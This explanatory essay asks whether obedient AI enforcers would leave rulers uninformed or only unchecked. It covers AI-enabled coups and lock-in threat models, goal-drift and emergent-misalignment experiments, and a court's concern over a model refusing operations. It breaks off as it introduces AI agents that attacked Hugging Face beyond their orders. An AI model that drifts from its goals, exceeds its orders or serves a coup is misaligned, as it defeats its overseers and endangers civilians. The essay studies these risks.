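# Whether silent machine enforcers blind rulers or only free them from checks

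## What do soldiers and police tell a ruler when they object?

Here, a ruler is the person or small group whose orders a state's armed forces and police carry out. Rulers almost never apply force themselves, but rely on soldiers, police officers and prison guards. An "enforcer" is anyone or anything, including a machine, that applies force or penalties on a ruler's orders. Human enforcers have always objected to some orders, by complaining, sending back worried reports, stalling and occasionally refusing. Political thinkers have mostly treated this as a limit on power, since a tyrant whose army will not fire cannot rule by terror. But an officer who objects often knows something the ruler does not, so his objection can also inform the ruler. If machines that never objected took over the work, the limit on power would disappear, but it is disputed whether the ruler would also lose knowledge.

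### The ruler as principal, the enforcer as agent

The ruler's difficulty is an example of what economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal gives a job to an agent, and this can go wrong for three reasons. First, the agent has his own aims. A ruler may want smuggling stopped, while his police captain wants a quiet life or owns a share in the boats. Second, the agent knows things the principal does not, such as which houses the smugglers use and how the town feels about them. Third, the principal cannot see how hard the agent is trying. If a month passes without arrests, the patrols may have scared the smugglers off, or the captain may not have sent any patrols.

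Suppose that doing the job properly sets the captain back *c* in effort, danger and forgone bribes, that inspectors catch an idle captain with probability *p*, and that he loses *L* if caught. If he cares only about his own gain, he does the job when *p* × *L* is at least *c*. If *c* is 10 and the chance of being caught is one in five, *L* has to be at least 50. If inspectors come less often and the chance falls to one in twenty, *L* has to be at least 200. The ruler can pay for more inspectors, or raise *L* by offering a good salary that an idle captain would lose and threatening him with a harsh prison term. He can also recruit captains who want the smuggling stopped anyway, for whom *c* is small.

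Rulers, unlike ordinary employers, have to worry that their agents are armed. Unhappy employees can slack or resign, but unhappy soldiers can also overthrow the ruler. Rulers have therefore long paid their guards generously, recruited from their own clan or faith, and set rival units to watch each other. A new method would be engineered loyalty, which is obedience to a chosen person or group that comes from design or training instead of pay, belief or fear. If it worked, it would solve both the problem of aims and the problem of effort, because the machine would have no interests of its own that conflict with its orders.

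Hidden knowledge is hardly a problem between two people with identical aims, since the agent would tell the principal whatever he needed to hear. A machine on patrol would also detect things that a ruler in his capital cannot see, but they would reach him only if someone had built the machine to report them, which is a separate design decision from building it to obey.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

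The vocabulary for objections comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Hirschman assumed that firms, associations and states all falter from time to time, and that they can often repair the damage if they notice it. Managers find out when customers or members leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. For soldiers and police, exit means desertion or resignation, and voice ranges from a report or a grumble to open refusal.

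Economists of the day much preferred exit to complaint. Milton Friedman had proposed school vouchers so that parents could express their views of a school by taking their children out of it, and he was impatient with the slow political channels they otherwise had to use. Hirschman replied, drily, that a person with less training in economics might suppose that the direct way to express a view is to express it. A complaint can tell a manager what is wrong, while exit shows only that something is.

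Hirschman had learned this partly from his own misjudgement in Nigeria, which Public Books' *Listen Closely* describes as one of the experiences behind the book. He had been puzzled that the Nigerian railway kept running badly even though lorries were taking its trade. He eventually concluded that the lorries made matters worse, because public money covered the lost revenue and the shippers who would have complained most had stopped using the trains. He saw a similar danger in public schools, where officials might be glad of the quiet once the most demanding parents had left.

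An army sits near the other end of Hirschman's scale. Soldiers cannot switch to a competing army, and most states punish desertion severely. Hirschman thought that organisations whose members have nowhere else to go would be forced to develop ways for members to reach the management. But near the end of the book he remarks that management's short-run interest lies in its own freedom of movement, so it will try to take both exit and voice away from members and turn feedback into a safety valve, which lets them complain without changing anything. The remark concerns organisations in general, but it describes many rulers, and it suggests that a ruler might choose silent enforcers whether or not their silence was good for him.

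Loyalty was Hirschman's third term and the least precise. He meant an attachment that keeps people in a failing organisation and speaking up when they could have left. The political theorist Brian Barry complained in 1974 that Hirschman could use loyalty to explain almost any outcome. Barry also pointed out that leaving and speaking up are separate decisions. People can do both, as James Mattis did in 2018 when he resigned as US defence secretary with a public letter explaining his disagreements with the president. They can also do neither, and stay silent in an organisation as it declines.

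Later theorists who modeled the book mathematically mostly kept the part about power. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* defines voice as members' capacity to take part in setting policy. Members give something up to use it, and in return they get a share of what everyone gains when the leadership prevents an exit. In Clark, Golder and Golder's 2017 model, a government takes something from a citizen, who can then leave, protest or put up with it. The government gives way only if it needs the citizen more than it needs what it took, and if the citizen could leave easily enough for the threat to be believable. Where both conditions hold, the citizen barely has to speak, since the government already knows that he could leave. Voice in this model is a bargaining move, and no one learns from a complaint that a policy is not working.

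By that reasoning, a conscript's complaint would be worthless because he cannot leave. Schoppa, in *Taking Voice Seriously*, objects that such approaches ignore how a lack of exits pushes people into collective action and voice. The objection seems right for soldiers, who live together, share their grievances and must rely on each other for any way out. Even when they lack the power to get their way, their complaints may contain information the ruler would want.

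### Four things an objection can report

What that something is varies, and a good deal of the dispute about machines comes from people having different objections in mind.

In the simplest kind of objection, soldiers and police complain about their own situation, saying that their pay is three months late, that they are exhausted, or that they find the work disgraceful. Rulers listen out of self-interest, because an aggrieved guard may later take a bribe to betray them.

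Other objections are reports that a policy is failing. Suppose a ruler sets up roadblocks to stop gunrunners. The corporal at one barrier can see that he is holding up lorries of grain while the guns go past by river at night. He may be content with his pay and his ruler and still report this.

Soldiers and police are the first to see overreach, meaning repression beyond what the population or the ruler's own supporters will bear. A patrol notices when friendly shopkeepers stop greeting it. Human enforcers also come from the society they police. When soldiers from farming families balk at firing on farmers, their reluctance gives the ruler a rough indication of opinion in the countryside that is hard for courtiers to falsify.

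Finally, a ruler can learn from an objection that someone else, such as a foreign intelligence service, a rival at court or a supplier, has corrupted or taken control of his enforcers. A lieutenant might report that his colonel is meeting strangers from across the border, or question an order that bears the ruler's seal but makes no sense coming from him. This kind of warning is possible only if somebody in the ranks is outside the plot.

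Replacing the corporal and the lieutenant with machines is certain to remove only their discontent. The problems they might have reported can remain, such as guns being moved by river. People who think of soldiers' objections mainly as grievances will therefore see little for a ruler to miss, but those who think of them as information about roadblocks and colonels will see a great deal.

Human enforcers are often unreliable informants. An officer who hates a policy has a reason to claim that it is failing, a lazy one may say that a town is too dangerous to patrol, and a frightened one may report success falsely. A ruler has to discount what they say, but he can give more weight to objections that put the speaker at risk, since few people would face a court martial over a fault they had invented. Replacing these enforcers with silent machines would remove only partial and self-interested reports,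 so the ruler would lose less information, if any, than if soldiers always told the truth.

### Warning and check

An objection from soldiers or police can both warn a ruler and check him. The warning is what he learns from it about what his order will bring about, whether or not he backs down. The check is their power to stop him or limit which orders he can get carried out, regardless of what he learns.

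A ruler might order a garrison commander to clear a market whose traders have not paid a new tax. The commander writes back that the traders have paid, that the local collector has kept the money, and that he will clear the market at dawn if the order stands. The ruler has learned something important and can still do everything he could before. In a second case, the ruler has already heard about the collector from an auditor, has known for years how stubborn this commander is, and wants the market gone anyway. The commander refuses, and no other unit is within reach. The ruler learns nothing from this objection, but the market stays open because he has no one else to clear it.

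Real refusals usually both inform a ruler and constrain him, so it is hard to tell from history which effect made him back down. When troops would not march and a ruler dropped his plan, the refusal may have changed his mind, or he may simply have had no troops to carry the plan out. Obedient machines would have let him make a mistake in the first case and given him what he wanted in the second.

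A silent machine enforcer carries out every order and volunteers no objection or doubt, so it provides neither a warning nor a check. A machine that obeyed every order but also reported what it found would provide warnings without being able to stop anyone. The silent machine also fits poorly with Hirschman's idea of loyalty, because his loyal member stays and speaks up. Its loyalty is the kind in the 2017 model by Clark, Golder and Golder, where "loyalty" is just the label for staying and doing nothing.

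Both sides agree that silent machine enforcers would remove a check on a ruler. One side holds that they would remove nothing else, because loyalty built in by engineers does not change in unintended ways, and a ruler with nothing to fear from his enforcers needs no warning from them. The other side holds that the machines' silence would also blind him, because soldiers and police used to expose bad policy, overreach and capture by outsiders when they objected, and these problems would now stay hidden until something failed.

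### How much force machines apply in late 2026

So far machines have taken over parts of the work of soldiers and police, nearly all of it in war. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* separates remotely piloted weapons, which a person controls throughout, from AI-assisted ones, where software tracks or recommends targets and a person decides to fire. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks a target with no further human intervention.

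Drones with machine vision in Ukraine are usually AI-assisted. The pilot marks a target and software steers the drone through the final stretch, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Both armies now do this routinely, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, and Ukraine's defence ministry said in September that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January. Dozens of Ukrainian units fly one model, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, whose onboard computer takes control for the last 500 metres, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

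The nearest thing to a silent machine enforcer documented in use is probably a small Russian drone that flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Its crew had sent it towards a petrol station without designating a target. Its software picked one, most likely the propane tanks it had been trained to recognise, but the drone missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and killed three people. A specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, called this the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. According to Hindustan Times, the drones in that raid had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, so none of them could report what it had struck. Ukrainian investigators worked out what had happened from the wreckage. The drone was silent because it lacked the hardware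 to report back, not because anyone had engineered it to be loyal.

Krone's *KI am Schlachtfeld* reports that Ukraine's forces hold to the principle that a human gives the order to attack, although no law obliges them to. But Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) described drones in Ukraine as increasingly able to choose targets themselves when Russian jamming cuts off the operator. Both accounts can be true if the drones can do more than policy allows. Semafor also noted that British defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose the targets.

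There is still no binding treaty on autonomous weapons. At a UN weapons conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, states gave themselves two years to develop an instrument on these weapons but did not decide whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Most countries wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one, Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported.

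No state has handed the work of its army or police to machines. Even at Zaporizhzhia, people chose the area, loaded the software and launched the drone, and any of them could have objected beforehand. No ruler has yet governed through enforcers that cannot object, so all the evidence on whether their silence would leave him uninformed is indirect. It comes from formal models, the record of human soldiers and police, government software that imposes penalties automatically, and the behaviour of AI systems doing other work.

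## Why might a ruler with loyal machines need no warning?

A ruler who replaces his human enforcers with silent machines would get rid of the people who could stop him and lose no knowledge he needs, if three premises hold. The first is that when enforcers speak up, the main thing he needs to learn is whether they will stay loyal. The second is that engineers can build machines whose loyalty does not change. The third is that he can learn by other means anything else his soldiers and police used to report.

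### What each premise contributes

An example with invented figures shows how the premises fit together. Suppose that soldiers' objections are worth 100 to a ruler in disasters avoided, 80 from what they reveal about the soldiers' own loyalty and 20 from everything else. If he replaces the soldiers with machines whose loyalty never changes, he no longer needs the information worth 80, because there will be no mutinies to warn him about. If informers, auditors and sensors recover three quarters of the other 20, he loses only 5, which he may find acceptable in exchange for an army that cannot overthrow him.

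The result depends heavily on how much of the value came from news about loyalty. If only 20 of the 100 came from that and 80 from news about other matters, the same informers would leave him 20 short. Without informers, he would lose everything his soldiers used to report on those other matters. If the machines' loyalty can change, news about loyalty matters again, and he is worse off than he was with soldiers, because a silent machine will not warn him that it has begun to obey somebody else.

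The argument would not need the premise that loyalty is the main thing to hear about if other channels reported everything else perfectly, because it would then not matter how much else there was. But informers and sensors are bound to miss something, so the ruler has to hope that what they miss is small.

Critics can dispute all three premises. Some will deny that what a ruler learns from soldiers' objections is mainly how loyal they are. AI researchers have not settled whether loyalty built into a machine would stay fixed, and it is also unclear how well surveillance or AI advisers could replace soldiers' reports.

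### Why loyalty might be the news that counts

Rulers have good reason to worry first about their enforcers' loyalty. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and note that a few battalions have been enough when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

A small part of an army can carry out a coup because soldiers mostly want to end up on the winning side. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson thought a tenth of an army might manage it, and he drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why. On Singh's account, plotters have to convince the rest of the army that they have already won, so they capture the radio station and announce that the generals are with them. Officers who would rather keep the old ruler hear nobody object, conclude that everyone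 else has changed sides, and keep quiet too. A ruler facing this risk would badly want an honest colonel to tell him what his soldiers were saying. If his machines really did obey only him, he would not need that warning, because their obedience would not depend on who seemed to be winning.

Much of what soldiers report on other subjects is also about loyalty. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which police, intelligence services and the military tie a government to its people. If a government angers these forces too much, or does too much harm to the part of the population they come from, they could overthrow it or stand aside while others do. The forces can also refuse particular orders, as whole organisations or as individuals. So when a patrol reports that friendly shopkeepers have stopped greeting it, the ruler worries partly because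 the soldiers have cousins among the shopkeepers. With machines on patrol, the shopkeepers' hatred is less dangerous to him.

Missing a warning would still be dangerous if the shopkeepers could hurt the ruler in some other way. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that faced such widespread dissatisfaction that it handed power back to a more democratic one, because the country could not function well unless people outside the army cooperated. But he argued that sufficiently powerful AI might replace those people too, and *AI-Enabled Coups* makes the same point about strikes. Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to taxes, comparing a state that lives off AI profits to one that lives off oil, which can take less notice of its citizens.

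The claim that a ruler with loyal machines needs no warning becomes more plausible as machines run more of the economy. A ruler who had automated only his police would still depend on farmers, dockers and taxpayers, and would want to know how much they would tolerate.

Other reports, such as the corporal's about guns going past his roadblock by river, have nothing to do with anyone's loyalty. The argument holds for these only if the ruler finds out some other way.

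### AI workforces loyal to one person

The writers who come closest to the argument warn about losing a check on the ruler, but say little about what the ruler himself would no longer know.

*AI-Enabled Coups* assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and public administration, and that can control robots capable of fully replacing soldiers. The paper describes this as well beyond the systems of 2025. Leaders must win and keep the allegiance of human staff, but they could have an AI workforce built to be loyal to one person or a small group. The paper does not predict that this would happen by default, since there would be pressure to make government and military systems follow the law. It argues that it could happen anyway because leaders would push for it, perhaps for everyday convenience and without any thought of a coup. It is also difficult to specify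 what a machine should do when the law, its orders and ordinary morality conflict.

In one scenario, officials buy robot soldiers during a stand-off with a rival power. In their hurry, they train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. As a result, the robots will carry out illegal orders from the head of state in some situations.

The paper calls human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders "a crucial check on power", and its remedies would mostly restore a check. It proposes training military AI to refuse unlawful orders and preventing any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. More tentatively, it suggests forbidding autonomous weapons to fire on a country's own citizens.

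Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) asked in *AGI and Lock-in* whether an institution could last for millions of years once AI can do any task as well and as cheaply as a person. Some states have fallen because the army or other essential supporters rebelled, or allowed a rebellion they could have stopped. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that a regime could eliminate this danger by automating its supporters' work with AI systems aligned with its goals. They say rebels could still win against loyal supporters, but think this implausible if the regime is much stronger than its population.

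This comes very close to claiming that warnings would be unnecessary, because it rules out the disloyalty they would warn of. But it only works if the AI systems stay aligned, and the paper is less certain about that. It judges it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate drift from internal causes, but concedes that it cannot identify and exclude every possible source.

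Kulveit and colleagues attach a similar condition. They expect AI systems to appeal to governments because, "if successfully controlled", the systems would not take bribes, build up power of their own or defy authority out of personal conviction. They also note that people can question a human official, whereas the workings of an AI bureaucracy might be too complex for anyone to review. They worry that citizens and their representatives would therefore lose influence over the state, not that a ruler might make mistakes he would have preferred to avoid.

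That emphasis is understandable, since blunders are not the main thing to fear from a tyrant. But it means these works support only half of the argument, that loyal machines would free a ruler from checks. They give hardly any reason to think the machines would have no other effect on him.

### When soldiers stop obeying

The best-known statistical evidence that soldiers' refusals matter comes from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They compiled 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede, and classed each as mainly violent or mainly nonviolent. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its full aim and had visibly contributed to the outcome. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. Chenoweth and Stephan also recorded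 whether the security forces had defected, which they defined as a large-scale breakdown in carrying out orders. Campaigns were much more likely to succeed where this happened, although some won without it.

The link between defection and success is probably weaker than it looks. If Singh is right that soldiers try to join the winning side, many of them will defect because the ruler is already losing. A huge crowd may also both frighten a government into resigning and persuade soldiers not to shoot, so defection and success would go together even if the defection had changed nothing. And when police clear the square on the first day, the protest may never grow into a campaign that historians record, so the data may miss many cases in which enforcers obeyed.

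Even so, at least some of the effect is probably real, because a ruler whose troops will not clear the streets has few ways of staying in office against a determined crowd. The check may also be strongest where no one sees it, because a ruler who expects soldiers to refuse may never give the order, leaving no refusal to count. Davidson pointed out that American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect one another to be, so a president who wanted their help in a coup would be asking a great deal of them.

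However, Chenoweth and Stephan's data do little to help settle the dispute about warnings. They record whether the forces stopped obeying, but not what the ruler knew beforehand or what he learned when it happened.

### Bangladesh in August 2024

In the summer of 2024, students in Bangladesh protested against a quota system for government jobs. After police and supporters of the ruling party attacked them, the movement grew into a demand that the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, resign. About ninety people died in clashes on 4 August, and the government imposed a curfew. Reuters, relying partly on unnamed officers, reported that the army chief, General Waker-uz-Zaman, spoke with his generals that night and that they decided their troops would not fire on civilians to enforce the curfew. He then told Hasina's office that his soldiers could not carry it out. The next day crowds marched into the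 capital and Hasina fled to India.

The general's message was a check because Hasina had no other force that could hold the city. But it came very late. United Nations investigators later estimated that as many as 1,400 people died during the protests, most of them shot by the security forces, so many enforcers had obeyed for weeks.

The news that the soldiers would not shoot was also a warning to Hasina, but a narrow one. She could see that the crowds were large and that people were dying, but not whether the soldiers would shoot. She heard that they would not some hours before she would have found out in the street, which may have saved her life. Yet the news was useful only because the soldiers were able to refuse. Silent machines would have enforced the curfew, so there would have been no refusal to report, and she might have kept her office at a terrible cost in lives.

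On this reading, Bangladesh fits the "only frees" argument fairly well. The check and the warning were both about the army's obedience, and machines would have made both unnecessary from the ruler's point of view. An opponent could answer that an officer who spoke up in July, when the students still wanted only a fairer chance at government jobs, might have persuaded her to call off the police before the country turned on her. She could have used that warning even with an army of machines, but the general's message came too late to serve that purpose.

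### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 soldiers' ability to refuse became an issue between the American military and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, was using Claude for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning, and wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

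Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, objected to such weapons mainly because current AI systems were not reliable enough to control them. He wrote in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that using these systems would put American troops and civilians at risk. He added that, without proper oversight, nobody could count on them to exercise "the critical judgment that our highly trained, professional troops exhibit every day". He did not rule the weapons out permanently, and he offered to work with the department to make them more reliable.

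Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that constitutional protections in the military depend on the idea that "there are humans who would, we hope, disobey illegal orders", and that fully autonomous weapons might not preserve those protections (Salon, 2026). He returned to the subject of refusal in a television interview hours after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk (CBS News, *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). In the version that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, he imagined ten million drones coordinated by one person or a few, and called for a conversation about "who is holding the button and who can say no".

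Most of this is about the check on rulers, but Amodei also worried in the interview that a machine might shoot a civilian, or its own side, where a human soldier would have shown better judgment. A soldier who holds his fire because he sees that his target is a shepherd knows something his commander does not. If he reports it, his hesitation is a warning as well as a check.

The department also worried about refusals by the machine. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the department's decision to exclude Anthropic from its supply chain. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges agreed that the department could reasonably fear people would die if Anthropic's model, Claude, refused to cooperate during active operations. The government had shown that Claude once refused to answer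 researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms of use. In a February statement, Amodei had maintained that the company never objected to particular military operations.

The court ruled two to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals the court cited and is challenging the decision. In August, a California court had ruled for the company in a parallel case under a different statute, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against it for speaking out. A spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department has stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

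The D.C. Circuit majority also looked beyond individual refusals. It concluded that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. By that reasoning, a model's disposition to refuse is itself a risk, regardless of who put it there or how good their motives were.

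The department feared that a machine might refuse a lawful order in the middle of a fight, while Amodei feared an army in which nobody would refuse an unlawful one. A promise to use AI only for lawful purposes does not settle who decides what is lawful at the moment of firing. In a human army, every soldier has some part in that decision. *AI-Enabled Coups* observes that military AI has so far been designed only to follow instructions, with human operators responsible for keeping within the law. If a government removed both the operators and the machines' capacity to refuse, it would have built weapons that carry out unlawful orders, even if its only aim was to make them dependable in battle.

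## Does loyalty built into a machine stay fixed?

A ruler who replaces his soldiers with loyal machines is betting that they will obey him for as long as he needs them. A rival or a foreign service might tamper with them, but their loyalty could also fail without interference. AI researchers call an unintended change in what a system pursues or obeys "drift". If drift never happened, the ruler could do without reports about his enforcers' loyalty. According to the argument for silent machines, those reports are most of what he would lose.

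Formation Research, a group that studies how societies might become permanently stuck in one state, is very confident that machines would not drift. It contrasts them with North Korea, whose regime tried to preserve its ideology but changed with every succession because each leader differed in personality, health and competence. The group argues that a digital ruler would not vary like this and could keep its control unchanged forever. It finds this alarming and wants ways to break such a regime. But it bases its confidence on what *AGI and Lock-in* says about storing data, and *AGI and Lock-in* expresses less confidence that a machine would keep acting on what it had stored.

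### Storing an aim without errors

The simplest way to protect stored data is to repeat it. If a machine holds its instructions in many copies and random damage changes one of them, the machine can correct it to match the majority. The chance that random damage will corrupt most of the copies falls exponentially as their number grows. More efficient codes give the same protection with only a modest amount of extra data.

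Errors in calculation have a similar remedy. Engineers can split a calculation into steps, run each step on several pieces of hardware, and pass on the most common result. For a calculation of *w* steps, the total work grows in proportion to *w* × log *w*, so going from a million steps to a billion raises the work per step by only about half.

This assumes that errors strike the copies independently. A meteor that hits a computer destroys every copy on it, so Finnveden and his co-authors would keep copies in many places around the world. They consider this part of their case solid, and it is hard to disagree. A ruler need not worry that the text of his machines' instructions will decay.

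### When the text survives but the loyalty fails

Error correction guarantees only that a machine stores its data and runs its programs correctly. Learning can still change the aim of a program that runs correctly, and machine enforcers would have to learn, since towns change and smugglers find new routes. If engineers could store the aim separately from what the machine learns, learning a new smuggling route would not change it. But human values seem to be spread across habits, intuitions and ways of thinking. *AGI and Lock-in* concedes that if AI systems turn out the same way, it is hard to be confident that learning would never shift their values.

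A machine can also fail its ruler when its aim has not changed. Suppose he orders his machines to fire on any armed column that approaches the capital without the day's password. A flood brings down the radio network, and a loyal regiment marches home without the password. A human sentry might recognise the colonel and hold fire, but the machines shoot because they are still following the ruler's order.

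Drift can be hard to tell from a sensible response to new facts. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest some signs of drift. One is that a less-informed copy of the system, given a fair summary of what a better-informed copy now wants, is confident that it breaks a rule the less-informed copy never wanted broken. Another is that copies reach different verdicts only because they received the same arguments in a different order.

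Restoring a machine to its original state removes any drift, but it also erases what the machine has learned about the present, which can make an outdated order more dangerous. The ruler therefore needs to know whether his problem is drift or an outdated order. Formation Research lists regular restarts among the ways to break up a machine-run regime, since the machine's goals would revert to an earlier version that no longer fitted the world.

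### Resets, fresh copies and votes

*AGI and Lock-in* describes preventing drift by testing a system in many simulated situations, including crises, and then returning it to the tested state as often as the job allows. Engineers could reset a machine at a roadblock every morning, but resetting one that had spent six months following a smuggling ring would make it forget the case. Instead, other systems with less exposure to the case would supervise that machine and keep testing it. They might not be able to judge every move, but they could stop anything catastrophic.

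For an important or puzzling decision, the regime would start a fresh copy of the original system and tell it only what it needed to judge the matter. Better still, it would start several copies, give each the evidence in a different order, and have them compare conclusions. To counter drift that is effectively random, it could also put the decision to many systems with slightly different backgrounds and follow the majority.

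Some questions might still produce disagreements nobody could resolve. A sufficiently cautious regime could then choose a safe but less than ideal option, and keep its machines away from such questions in future. In the extreme, it could halt technological and social change altogether, so that nothing new came up. The paper gives this as one reason for its especially high confidence that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth. Halting change would not suit a ruler with hostile neighbours, because he would have to keep improving his weapons.

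All these methods preserve or restore the original system, so they help only if that system was loyal. Finnveden and his co-authors acknowledge that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of building AI that reliably pursues the aims its makers intend. They think a simplified version is probably solvable with enough time and money. The regime they have in mind would need machines only about as capable as people, and it could use slow, wasteful safety methods because it would be strong enough to ban competing AI. A ruler in an arms race would lack both the time for such methods and the power to impose a ban. Even if alignment were solved, their reservation that they cannot rule out every source of drift would still apply.

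### Why extra copies stop helping

Majority voting works very well against independent errors. Suppose five copies of a system judge whether an order really comes from the ruler, and each is independently wrong 10 per cent of the time. The majority is wrong only when at least three copies are. There are ten ways to choose three copies out of five, so the chance of exactly three errors is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81 per cent. Four or five errors add about 0.05 per cent, so the majority is wrong about 0.9 per cent of the time.

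The result is different if the copies err because of a defect they all share. All five are then wrong together, and the majority errs 10 per cent of the time, as often as a single copy would.

Real systems would probably have both kinds of error. Suppose a shared fault makes every copy wrong in 1 per cent of cases, and the copies err independently in the other 99 per cent, as before.

| Number of copies | Majority wrong, independent errors only | Majority wrong, with a 1% shared fault added |
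|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 1.1% |
| 21 | about 0.0001% | 1.0% |

Using five copies instead of one removes most of the errors, but the shared fault keeps the error rate from falling below 1 per cent, so going from nine copies to twenty-one removes very few more.

Shared faults also make it more likely that all the machines will fail together. If each of 100,000 soldiers has an independent 1 per cent chance of turning on the ruler, about 1,000 will do so, and the other 99,000 can stop them. If 100,000 identical machines have a 1 per cent chance of a shared fault that turns them all against him, most likely none will turn. The average number of traitors is the same in both cases, but only the machines could leave him with no defenders. Real soldiers are not fully independent, since they watch one another and join whoever seems to be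 winning, but a mutiny has to spread from person to person, and the ruler may hear of it before it reaches everyone.

The obvious remedy is to buy machines of several designs, which helps to the extent that the designs fail for different reasons. But developers often train their models on similar text with similar methods, so machines from three suppliers might fail for some of the same reasons.

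### Experiments on goal drift

Researchers have begun to measure drift in AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks using software tools. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage an imaginary investment fund. Each model was told to pursue one aim, such as cutting the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund, and bought and sold shares round by round. It also received emails from investors and news stories that favoured a conflicting aim, such as profit, but did not directly instruct it to switch. The researchers measured drift as the fall in the share of the budget that went to the assigned aim, compared with a run without pressure. A model that put 80 per cent of its money into low-emission companies without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure would score 0.2.

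All four models drifted when the instructions simply stated the aim. They scored between 0.25 and 0.37 when the aim was to cut emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 when it was to make profits. Telling the models that this was their only aim, and that they should completely ignore the other aim, nearly eliminated the drift. That is encouraging for a ruler, who can make his orders just as emphatic.

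But emphatic instructions were not enough in another version of the test, where the models had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. The models drifted more the longer they had pursued profit, and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the steadiest of the four, never made a wrong new investment in 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell all the shares left over from the profit phase. The other models also drifted more by failing to act than by acting wrongly. The most likely cause is that the models tended to imitate whatever pattern already filled their record, but Arike and colleagues call their evidence for this only suggestive. A ruler who imposed a year of curfews and then wanted ordinary policing back would need a similar change of course from his machines.

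Newer models resist drift better, but many have trouble correcting drift that another model began. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the investment test with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the same kind of pressure, with emphatic instructions, these models showed practically no drift over 30 rounds. The researchers then had each model take over a fund from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted, and run it for ten more rounds with the old record in view. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Versions of Gemini and Claude that reason at length before acting usually identified the right aim but struggled to pursue it effectively. In a harder handover that followed a long detour, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned aim. Many of the others invested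 new money correctly but kept the wrong shares.

The models that took over had not drifted, but reading a drifted predecessor's record was enough to lead several of them astray. Consulting fresh copies of a machine enforcer carries the same risk, because a fresh copy would need to know what had been happening in its district, and much of that would come from the records of the machine it replaced. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes giving the copies different summaries instead of one long record for this reason. Nobody can avoid the risk entirely, because a copy needs some information about a case to judge it.

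Menon and colleagues also found that some models held too firmly to their original goal. When the researchers changed the instructions partway through, replacing the goal of profit with lower emissions, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Machines like that would keep following a ruler's old orders after he had changed his mind.

### When new training changes more than it should

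A ruler would also have to retrain his machines from time to time, and retraining can change far more than engineers intend. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did. The effect did not appear when the training examples included a harmless reason for the flaws, such as a class on computer security.

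Teaching a ruler's machines to enforce one new censorship rule might also change how they behaved at roadblocks. Every machine would presumably receive the same update, so they would all have the same fault. His engineers could guard against this by retesting the machines after each update, and Finnveden and his co-authors suggest looking for the smallest change that teaches the new skill. But the engineers would have to think of testing behaviour at roadblocks after an update meant only to change censorship.

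### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest documented case of AI agents going beyond their orders happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research learned during six days at OpenAI.

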